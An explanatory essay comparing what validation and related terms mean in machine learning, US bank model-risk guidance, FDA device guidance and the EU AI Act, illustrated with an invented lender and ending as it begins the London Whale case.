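# What validation, robustness and explainability mean in machine learning, bank risk management, technical standards and law

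## Four communities that share a vocabulary

People commonly demand validation, robustness and explainability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, particularly those that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. In everyday English, validating a system means checking that it does what it should. A robust system keeps working when conditions change, and an explainable one lets a person understand how it arrived at a result. Machine learning researchers, bank model-risk staff, standards committees and legislators have each given these words technical meanings, at different times and for different purposes, and those meanings often differ.

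These differences in meaning matter because the four groups increasingly borrow from one another. Legislators who write "robust" into a statute usually leave the engineering detail to a standards committee. The committee draws on research papers, and a bank that must comply gives the resulting text to its model-risk staff. By then, "robust" may no longer mean what the legislators intended.

### What each community produces

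Machine learning is the branch of computing that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Its researchers produce papers and benchmarks (shared sets of test problems with a fixed scoring rule). A researcher's standing depends on results that other groups can reproduce and compare, so a useful definition is one that anyone can apply and get the same number. Such a definition may be narrow, but readers know which experiment it came from and seldom mistake it for a claim about banks or hospitals.

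Banks took up the subject because they use models to price loans, set reserves and detect fraud, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise this work. They issue guidance that describes sound practice, which bank staff turn into internal policy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by all three agencies, defines "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions that rely on a model's output. It mentions financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed management decisions. Harm to an applicant whom a model wrongly turns away counts only indirectly, through the business the bank loses or the law it breaks.

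Standards committees write specifications by consensus. In Europe the work on AI falls largely to JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. According to the European Commission, its experts come from industry, society and academia and join through their national standards bodies. Members want a text that a manufacturer can build to and an assessor can check. Competing firms must also all accept it, which tends to favour general wording.

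Legislators produce binding law. The main example here is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the people it protects are outside the firm that builds or uses the system. Authorities can fine a firm that breaches the Act, so there is reason to argue over exactly what each word covers.

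### An invented lender

A fictitious US national bank with $60 billion in assets makes personal loans at home and, through a subsidiary, in Ireland. Both businesses use the same software to decide which applicants to refuse.

The bank holds records of 400,000 past loans. Each record contains 40 facts about the borrower at the time of application, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, together with whether the borrower defaulted within two years. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a formula, called its parameters, until the formula's predictions fit these records. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines training data in much the same way, as data for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters".

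Training produces the model, a mathematical function *f* that takes the 40 facts about a new applicant, *x*, and returns *f*(*x*), the estimated probability of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 0.08, so it refuses an applicant with an estimate of 0.11.

The model affects people only as part of a system, which also includes the feed that fetches an applicant's income, the code that applies the 0.08 cut-off, the template for the refusal letter, and the loan officers who recheck borderline cases.

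Official texts draw this line in different places. The US agencies define a model as any complex "method, system, or approach" that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. A system can therefore be a model. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theory. If the bank also has a fixed rule refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed 45% of income, and the rule has no basis in statistical or economic theory, it falls outside the US definition, though applicants may not notice whether a rule or a model refused them. EU legislators regulate the "AI system", a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

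The intended purpose is the use, users and conditions that the provider specifies for the system. In EU terms, the provider is whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the bank has specified unsecured loans of up to €25,000, or the dollar equivalent, to salaried adults. If a branch manager starts using the same scores to set credit-card limits for the self-employed, the bank is using the model outside its intended purpose, even though the model itself has not changed. The US agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when a bank misapplies it, and they suggest further analysis before any such extension.

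In EU law, the duties that apply also depend partly on the purpose the provider states. According to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function where its purpose "as determined by the provider" is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A regulated firm therefore writes part of the description that others will use to judge its product.

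### How a definition gains force

A definition in a research paper is not binding, so a lender can ignore a researcher's proposed measure of robustness without consequence. Such definitions spread when other researchers adopt them, when programmers build them into common software, and when people who learned them at university go to work for banks.

Supervisory guidance carries more weight, although since April 2026 it has been hard to say how much. The US agencies wrote that their guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. An examiner who objects to the lender's validation work therefore has to argue that the weakness is unsafe or unlawful, not just that it departs from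 the guidance. The guidance will probably still shape how large banks define these terms and organise themselves, because it remains the agencies' fullest account of what they consider sound, but a bank that adopts narrower definitions breaks no rule by doing so.

Firms adopt voluntary technical standards because customers ask for them or because a certificate reassures the board. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission accepts that it helps firms set up an AI management system, but considers that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard. A lender with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot assume that it has met the Act's similarly named requirement.

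A European standard can acquire legal effect in a way that an ordinary voluntary standard cannot. The Commission first issues a formal request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, it requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC then draft and publish the text. Commission officials attend meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps legal requirements to clauses, and the document is then a harmonised standard.

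Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Under the amended wording of Article 40 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited standard also conforms to the Act's requirements for such systems. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the public authority, which has to disprove conformity. Following the standard remains voluntary, but if the lender chooses another way to show compliance, it has to persuade the authority that its own reading of the law is correct.

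The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a committee defines robustness in terms of one kind of disturbance, a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption for that kind and must still satisfy the law on any other kinds it covers. Much may depend on how clearly the annex marks the limits of what the standard covers. Codes of practice, another instrument under the Act, give no presumption, as the legislators noted when they amended the Act.

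The arrangement gives a drafting committee unusual influence over what a legal word means in practice, and outsiders can find its work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The rules in December 2026

On 17 April 2026, the joint US guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, issued in April 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. SR 26-2 therefore applies to the lender's default model but not to a language model that drafts its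 refusal letters, although the agencies still expect the bank's general risk management to govern such tools. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which dealt directly with this kind of lending. The agencies announced at the same time that they would ask for public input on banks' use of AI.

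State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers credit decisions among other uses. The OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and the April principles remain in place for the rest. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

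The framework's title is an example of shifting vocabulary. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law used to call artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. The term therefore covers the lender's default model, a formula with 40 inputs, whereas researchers generally reserve it for a hypothetical or future AI that far exceeds human ability.

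In the EU, the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley includes credit among the high-risk uses, so the lender's Irish business has until December 2027. The legislators gave delays with standards and national authorities as their reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties only once it had confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply from those dates even if the standards are unfinished.

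A transitional clause may matter as much to the lender as the new date. If the lender puts its system into service in Ireland before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. Lenders routinely retrain such models, so the clause's effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a design change.

The dates have not moved again. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still puts the Act's full effect in 2028. Article 40 has applied since August 2026, so a standard can be cited under it before the corresponding duties begin.

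EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect, after citation in the Official Journal, to 14 October. It covers how a provider should organise itself and does not measure whether a model withstands changed conditions. Its legal reach is also not obvious, because for high-risk systems Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, outside that section.

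Work on robustness is much further behind. Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, the separate robustness standard (draft number prEN 18229-5), has a starting date of 4 August 2026, according to the project page from DIN, the German standards body. That left less than 16 months for the committee to draft the standard and the Commission to review it before lenders' duties begin.

### When two meanings conflict

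Two meanings of a word conflict, for a given requirement, if a system could satisfy the requirement under one meaning and fail it under the other. A difference in usage alone is not enough, because it can be harmless. For example, a limit of 5% on wrong predictions and a minimum of 95% correct ones are worded differently, but exactly the same systems pass both.

Suppose a rule requires the lender's AI to predict default accurately. The data scientists take "AI" to mean the trained model, which performs well when they test it on past records that weren't used in training. But in the live system, a faulty feed supplies monthly income instead of annual income. For an applicant who earns €48,000 a year, the model receives an income of €4,000, her estimated probability of default rises from 0.03 to 0.19, and the bank refuses her. The lender therefore meets the rule if "AI" means the model, but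 not if it means the whole system.

The phrase "for a given requirement" is included because context can remove a conflict. "Accurate for salaried applicants" and "accurate for all applicants" are equivalent in a rule about a loan that only salaried people can take, but they differ in a rule about the bank's whole loan book.

It also matters whether the lender demonstrates less or more than the authority asked for. If the authority wants accuracy for everyone and the lender demonstrates it only for salaried applicants, other applicants may go unprotected. If the lender demonstrates more than the authority asked for, only the lender may be worse off, because it has paid for the extra testing. The test identifies cases where a system could pass on one reading and fail on another. It is not evidence that any firm has taken advantage of the difference, deliberately or by accident.

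Most conflicts of this kind arise because a definition is incomplete. A complete definition must specify five things, shown in the table for the rule about accurate predictions.

| What the definition must settle | An answer under which the lender might pass | An answer under which the same lender might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A property of what? | The trained model | The whole system, including the income feed |
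| Under which conditions? | An economy like that of the past loans | A recession with rising unemployment |
| Measured against what? | The older scoring method that the model replaced | A fixed ceiling on wrong refusals |
| Shown to whom? | Managers, who see one average figure | An examiner, who sees results for each type of loan |
| Judged by whom? | The team that built the model | Reviewers with no stake in its approval |

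Who the audience is and who judges the evidence can change the outcome even when the system and its measured performance stay the same. A manager who sees only a model's average performance may not know that it does badly on one type of loan, and so has no reason to object. Under a presumption of conformity, once a cited standard covers a requirement, the lender no longer has to convince the authority judging the system that its test was the right one. The authority has to find grounds for saying that it was not.

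## Validation as tuning a model, and as proof that a product suits its use

In machine learning, validation is a step in model building where developers compare candidate models and adjust settings. In engineering, it means gathering evidence that a product suits its intended use. A firm can do either one without doing the other.

### Training, validating and testing a model

The invented lender first divides its 400,000 loan records at random into a training set of 240,000, a validation set of 80,000 and a test set of 80,000.

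Training sets a model's parameters automatically, but data scientists must choose some other settings, called hyperparameters, in advance. Suppose the lender uses a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds €30,000. The algorithm picks the questions, and the data scientists decide how long the chain may be. A chain of only two questions is too crude to separate good risks from bad ones, a fault called underfitting. With a chain of 30, the tree may overfit, which means that it isolates almost every past borrower and in effect memorises who defaulted, including people whose bad luck has no bearing on the next applicant. An overfitted model scores very well on the records used to train it, so data scientists cannot use those scores to choose the best length.

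The lender therefore trains 100 candidate models with different settings, scores each on the validation set and chooses the one with the highest score. It then scores that model once on the test set and reports the result as its estimate of performance on new applicants.

### Why the winning score is too high

The lender needs a third data set because a score is no longer a fair estimate of a model's performance once the lender has used it to choose that model.

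Suppose 100 candidates each have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would be right about 80% of cases in the long run. The developer scores them on 1,000 validation cases. Chance makes each score land a little above or below 80%, and the typical size of the miss, the standard error, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

About two thirds of the candidates will therefore score between 78.7% and 81.3%. But the developer picks the highest score, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal (bell-shaped) curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard errors above the mean. The expected winning score is

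80% + 2.51 × 1.26 points ≈ 83.2%.

The candidates are equally good, so the extra 3.2 points are pure luck. On fresh cases the winner would average 80%.

Trying more candidates increases the inflation, and scoring them on more cases reduces it. With 10 candidates the expected best score is 81.9%, and with 1,000 it is 84.1%. If the developer still tries 100 candidates but scores them on 10,000 cases, the expected best score falls to 81.0%.

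If a rule sets a pass mark and validation scores count as evidence, a developer can pass just by trying enough models. Suppose the rule requires 82% accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would reach that mark on 1,000 fresh cases only about 6% of the time, but the best of 100 such models would almost always reach it on the validation set.

The figure of 83.2% assumes that the validation cases are independent random draws from the population of interest, that the candidates are equally accurate, that their errors are independent of one another, and that the normal curve approximates the scores well, which it does with 1,000 cases. The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic, because candidates trained on the same records tend to misjudge the same borrowers, which makes their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the expected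 inflation would halve, to about 1.6 points. If the candidates differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real.

The direction of the bias depends only on the assumption that each candidate's score equals its true accuracy on average. If B is the candidate with the highest true accuracy, the winning score is always at least as high as B's score, so its average is at least B's true accuracy. The winner's true accuracy cannot exceed B's, so the winning score is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true accuracy.

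With 80,000 validation records, the inflation would be only about 0.35 points under the same assumptions. But if the lender chose among 100 candidates by their results on only 1,000 Irish loans, the inflation would again be about 3 points.

The test score has no such upward bias, although on 1,000 cases it would still have a standard error of about 1.26 points. It loses this advantage if the developers dislike the result, adjust the model and test again, because they are then selecting on the test set. After enough rounds, the test set serves as another validation set.

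### Cross-validation and data leakage

A developer with only 1,000 records may not be able to spare 400 of them for validation and testing. The usual remedy is cross-validation. The developer divides the records into, say, five equal parts, trains a candidate model on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The candidate's result is the average of the five scores. Every record is used for both training and scoring, but never in the same round.

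Choosing the candidate model with the best average score still favours models that scored well partly by chance. A fair estimate of the chosen model's performance requires either a separate test set or nested cross-validation, in which the developer repeats the whole selection process in each round and scores the chosen model on data that the process did not use.

Data leakage can spoil all of these procedures. It occurs when information from the held-out records, or information that will not exist when the model is in use, gets into training or selection. At the lender, a customer with three past loans may have two in the training set and one in the test set, so the model is tested on someone it was trained on. A field for calls from the debt collection department predicts default very well, but only because the department fills it in after payments stop. Leakage can also occur if the data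 scientists picked their 40 facts from a list of 500 by checking which ones were correlated with default across all 400,000 records, and only then split the data.

The lender can prevent much of this leakage by keeping all of a customer's loans in one set, testing on loans made after those it trained on, and using only the training set to make choices that depend on the data. A reviewer who reads only the description of the procedure may not notice leakage, because a developer can follow every step and still report a score that is far too high.

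### Verification and validation in engineering

Engineers verify a product by checking it against its written specification, and validate it by checking that it serves its intended use. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, describes this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system. It also gives several official definitions of validation. ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The 2004 software standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) calls for evidence that the software and its associated products "solve the right problem".

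A system can pass verification but fail validation, as the lender's faulty income feed shows. Suppose the specification requires only that the feed supply each applicant's income as a positive number in euros. A feed that sends monthly instead of annual income meets this requirement and passes verification, but the bank wrongly refuses applicants, so the system fails validation. Further checks against the same specification would not reveal the fault, because the specification doesn't require the income to be annual.

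Official vocabularies differ on how verification and validation relate. IUPAC's *validation*, an entry in the international chemistry union's terminology, repeats the ISO definition but notes that the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". On that definition, a product must meet its specification to be valid. The ISO wording seems to allow a valid product that doesn't. Suppose the lender's specification requires an answer within one second and the system takes 1.3 seconds. The system fails verification, but if the loan officers don't mind the delay, it could still satisfy every requirement of its intended use.

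The engineering definition also allows several kinds of evidence. According to Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the electrotechnical standards body's online vocabulary, the conditions of use may be "real or simulated". The lender could therefore run past applications through its whole system and count the results as evidence, provided the simulation is close enough to real use. A machine learning test set could be part of that simulation. IUPAC also accepts document review as a source of objective evidence. That is reasonable for some requirements, such as whether a manual exists, but document review alone would be weak evidence that borrowers can repay.

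### The clash in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses the double meaning of "validation" in draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers what manufacturers should submit to market a device that uses AI. In it, FDA says that the AI community often uses "validation" for data curation or model tuning, and cites an international regulators' glossary for that usage. US device regulations at the time defined the word as confirmation by objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled".

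FDA adopted the regulatory definition and advised applicants not to use "validation" for training and tuning. It classes both as "development", along with "tuning evaluation", which it says developers often call internal testing. FDA uses "test data" to mean data for verification and validation, and it wants manufacturers to explain how they keep this data separate from development.

Under the draft, a manufacturer validating a device should show that it consistently meets its performance specifications and that its intended users can understand and operate it. For the lender, this would mean checking whether loan officers know what an estimate of 0.11 means, which scoring the model on a validation set cannot show.

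FDA also recommends more than a random split of the data. It says test data should generally come from different clinical sites from the development data, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. In FDA's example, every photograph of a melanoma in the training data includes a ruler, so a model may learn to recognise rulers. The model will also score well on the test photographs if they have the same flaw, and a random split of one collection would reproduce the flaw in both sets.

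Manufacturers may clean their development data by removing incomplete records, but FDA says they should process test data only in ways that reflect the data the model will receive in use. A lender that deleted test applications with no stated income, for example, would be measuring performance on more complete applications than the ones it receives. FDA also wants a record of which model version the manufacturer tested, so that nobody adjusts the model after seeing the test results without the agency's agreement.

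The draft leaves some confusion. FDA uses "validation data" to mean the data used in its own kind of validation, which machine learning developers would call test data. FDA recommends that validation data sufficiently represent the intended patients. A developer who missed the explanation of terms could collect a representative tuning set and then test the device on patients from a single hospital. That would follow the recommendation as machine learning researchers would read it, but FDA wants the test data to be representative.

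The guidance has remained a draft. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and its web page still carried the label "Not for implementation" in July. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that a list published on 1 October had moved the guidance to the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. No final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would contain only non-binding recommendations.

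### A definition that moved

The definition that FDA adopted in the draft is no longer in the regulations. It was in section 820.3(z) of Title 21, where the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists two subtypes. Process validation meant establishing that a process consistently produces a result meeting its specifications. Design validation meant establishing that the device's specifications "conform with user needs and intended use(s)". Verification, defined separately, meant confirming that "specified requirements have been fulfilled".

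Revised rules took effect on 2 February 2026 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2026). The current text (eCFR, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024) takes its definitions of validation and verification from ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, and from the terminology clause of ISO 9000, rather than defining the terms itself. A private standards body's definition of validation is now part of US device law, and a manufacturer that breaches the requirements built on it faces regulatory action.

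FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) made the change to align FDA's terms with the international standards. FDA had proposed keeping definitions of process validation and design validation, but dropped them as unnecessary because, it said, the standards already covered the ideas through terms such as "process", "validation" and "design and development".

The old definition required evidence that a device's requirements "can be consistently" met, while the ISO definition requires evidence that they "have been fulfilled". Read literally, the new wording is weaker, since one successful trial might satisfy it unless the requirements themselves demand consistency. The practical effect is probably small, because FDA says the requirements as a whole are substantially the same, and its draft AI guidance separately calls for consistent performance. FDA also promised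 in that draft to update its references to the old rules.

### Two meanings in the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "validation data" and "testing data" but not "validation" on its own, so legislators did not choose between the meanings. Article 3(30) uses the machine learning meaning, defining validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters" and learning process, partly to prevent underfitting or overfitting. The next definition allows the validation set to be part of the training set, with a fixed or variable split, which permits cross-validation.

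Article 3(32) defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before the provider markets it or puts it into service. This is close to what machine learning developers call test data. The evaluation also resembles verification, because it compares the system's performance with an expectation set in advance. If that expectation is wrong for the intended purpose, confirming it does not help the people affected.

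The same data can therefore have different names on either side of the Atlantic.

| What the data are for | Machine learning | FDA's draft guidance | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the parameters | Training data | Training data, part of development data | Training data |
| Tuning settings and comparing candidates | Validation data | Tuning and tuning evaluation data, part of development data | Validation data |
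| Estimating the chosen model's performance | Test data | Test data or validation data | Testing data |

The Act's duties for high-risk systems use these words differently across articles. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. "Validation" has its machine learning meaning here, because it describes the data set defined in Article 3. The duty applies only when a provider uses such data sets, so Article 10 does not require a provider to have a validation set.

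Article 9 comes closest to product validation, although it uses only the term "testing". Testing must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Checking compliance with the thresholds is verification, while ensuring performance for the intended purpose is validation in the engineering sense. An engineer who searched the Act for "validation" could therefore miss Article 9.

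Article 17 is less clear. It requires the provider's quality management system to include "examination, test and validation procedures" to be carried out before, during and after development. The engineering meaning is more natural here, because the same list includes design verification and because developers do not tune a model after they have finished developing it. But since the Act does not define "validation", a provider could argue that its routine for tuning models meets that part of the duty. Even then, Article 9 would still require the provider to test the AI system for its intended purpose.

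The inflated winning score matters under Article 13, which covers instructions for use. The provider must state the level of accuracy against which it has "tested and validated" the system and which can be expected. In the example of the 100 equal candidates, a provider might cite its model's validation score of 83.2%. But users can expect 80%, so the reference to expected accuracy should rule out reporting the higher figure.

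ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a standard that the European bodies adopted unchanged in 2023, uses both meanings of validation. It covers "Validation and test data" under machine learning concepts and "AI verification and validation" in a separate clause. It also lists "Continuous validation" as a stage that follows deployment in an AI system's life.

### The lender under both meanings

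Suppose a rule requires the lender to validate its credit system but doesn't define "validate". Bank staff might take it as a call for independent review, but this section compares only the machine learning meaning with product validation. The system is intended for salaried applicants in the US and Ireland, and one requirement of that use is that no more than 4% of approved borrowers in either country default within two years.

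The data scientists follow the machine learning procedure and avoid leakage. They compare 100 candidate models on validation data, choose one and test it once on 80,000 records, of which 1,200 are Irish. The model would have approved 71,000 of these borrowers, of whom 2,210 (3.1%) defaulted. The default rate looks comfortably low, and the team reports that it has validated the model.

The same results are much worse for Ireland when broken down by country. Among the borrowers the model would have approved, 2,100 of 70,000 in the US defaulted (3%), compared with 110 of 1,000 in Ireland (11%). The field for missed payments is often blank in the Irish data, and the model treats a blank as zero, so it rates risky applicants as safe and approves loans they cannot repay. The system fails product validation for use in Ireland, although the team carried out every step of the machine learning procedure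 correctly. A breakdown by country would not fix another limit of the records, which is that they cover only people the bank lent to, while the system must also assess people like those the bank used to refuse.

In the reverse case, suppose the lender builds a simple scoring formula with every setting fixed in advance. It fits the formula to all 400,000 records, without comparing candidates or setting any records aside for testing. It then uses the complete system, including loan officers, to decide real applications in both countries for six months. Afterward it returns to its old method and follows the new loans for two years. Of the 14,000 approved US borrowers, 2.8% default, as do 2.9% of the 4,000 approved in Ireland. Both samples are large enough to make a true rate above 4% unlikely. If the system also meets its other requirements, the lender has validated the product.

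A reviewer who expects the machine learning procedure would find no validation set and no validation score, so the system would fail the review. This would do borrowers little harm, since the pilot gives better evidence of how the system treats them than a validation score would. The burden falls mainly on the lender, which may have to repeat work to satisfy the reviewer. In the earlier case, much of the harm falls on the Irish borrowers. The statement that the team had validated the model would not alert them or the lender's managers to the problem.

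## Validation as independent review in banks, and as a legal test in lending and hiring

Bank staff use "validation" for a critical review of a model by people able to challenge those who built it. A validation can properly end with the reviewers approving the model, restricting its use, sending it back or rejecting it. Under the engineering definition, by contrast, a product that does not suit its intended use is not valid. The word has further meanings in US lending and employment law, where it refers to evidence that an organisation needs before it can rely on certain scores or tests.

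### What bank reviewers do

The US agencies' SR 26-2 describes validation as evaluating whether models "perform as expected", including their reliability and limitations. Validation has three components: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine how the developers designed, built and tested the model, and which data and assumptions they chose. At the invented lender, a reviewer who reads the code might notice that it turns a blank in the missed-payments field into a zero. She could find this fault before the bank approves any Irish loans.

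Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose the lender approves 5,000 loans with an average estimated default probability of 3%. The model therefore predicts 150 defaults, but 190 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard error is

√(5,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 12 defaults,

so the excess of 40 is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. But borrowers tend to default together when unemployment rises, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The reviewers have to judge whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and the calculation cannot settle that for them.

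Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may rebuild the model or adjust its output by hand, which bankers call an overlay.

All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A reviewer who finds the blank-field fault but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

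Bank validation is therefore an ongoing activity of the organisation, not a property of the model or a portion of the data. Two banks can buy identical software, but only one of them may validate it properly. Validation can also go out of date. The 2011 guidance called for a bank's list of models to include how long it expected each one to remain valid.

The bank sets its own performance thresholds, so it largely decides what "as expected" means. If the lender expects 11% of its Irish borrowers to default and charges enough interest to cover the losses, a model that approves Irish borrowers who default at that rate performs as expected. It would still fail the requirement in the earlier example that no more than 4% of approved borrowers default.

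### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The old guidance, SR 11-7, is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law, and many people considered it too prescriptive. Its replacement, which is 12 pages long rather than 21, expressly sets no enforceable standards. It keeps the three components but describes them much more briefly.

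| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in the result | Challengers have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity"; quality does not depend on organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Allowed where, for example, data are too scarce, with disclosure and compensating controls | Allowed where, for example, there is an urgent business need, with disclosure and appropriate controls |
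| Repeat reviews | At least once a year, with full validation at some fixed interval as good practice | Timing varies with the model and practical constraints |
| Vendor models | The bank should require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the product | The bank should understand the product, but may not receive its code, data or methodology |
| Theory | Published research and sound industry practice should generally support the design | Theory may matter for some models; other assessments may be more practical for others |

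The law firm Orrick concludes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies have de-emphasised independence. That seems right, although the earlier position was less strict than its reputation. The 2011 guidance described independence as "not an end in itself" and let developers do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. It also called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and recommended tying pay to the quality of the review. SR 26-2 omits both points. It mentions misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest, but leaves the remedy to the bank.

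The change on using models before validation is finished could matter more. A reviewer can check whether data are scarce, but the claim of an "urgent business need" comes from the people whose model is under review. The 2011 guidance allowed temporary exceptions to normal validation procedures, subject to other controls such as deadlines for finishing the work. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should still tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use, but the guidance does not mention a deadline.

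Another change in SR 26-2 brings bank validation closer to the machine learning meaning. In 2011 the agencies wrote that performance on held-out data was important but no substitute for back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Testing on a random split of the lender's 400,000 past loans would not count as back-testing, because the training and test loans come from the same years. SR 26-2 lists both back-testing and tests carried out during development as forms that outcomes analysis can take. Reviewers must still consider whether the results are reasonable and do more if necessary, but a bank could now present a good test-set score as its outcomes analysis without contradicting SR 26-2.

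The agencies' more relaxed view of theory suits machine learning, since no economic theory explains why an algorithm combined 40 facts in a particular way. They suggest using measures of interpretability instead, or benchmarking, comparing the model with others. Both can help, but agreement between models is weak evidence if their developers trained them on the same flawed records. The Federal Reserve and OCC similarly warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

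Both texts say that banks should monitor the results of vendor models after purchase. The older text went further in telling banks what to demand from vendors, and said they should have a contingency plan in case a vendor withdrew the product. Because a bank might not see the code, the older text suggested testing how the output responds to changed inputs, which a bank can do without the vendor's help.

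British supervisors have kept independence as a central requirement. Supervisory statement SS1/23, published by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority in 2023, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. One of its five principles is that validation should provide ongoing, independent and effective challenge. The statement covers independent review, process verification (checking that inputs, code and reports work as designed) and periodic revalidation separately. SS1/23 therefore remains closer to SR 11-7 than SR 26-2 does. An international bank could organise its reviews in a way that satisfies SR 26-2 but not SS1/23.

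### The London Whale model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office in London had built up positions so large that other traders nicknamed the man responsible the London Whale. Two 2013 reports, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and one published in January by the bank's own task force, examined a model that the bank had reviewed and approved.

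The model calculated value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on no more than one trading day in 20. The bank limited VaR, so a higher figure left traders less room to add to their positions. In January 2012 the office's VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row, according to the subcommittee.

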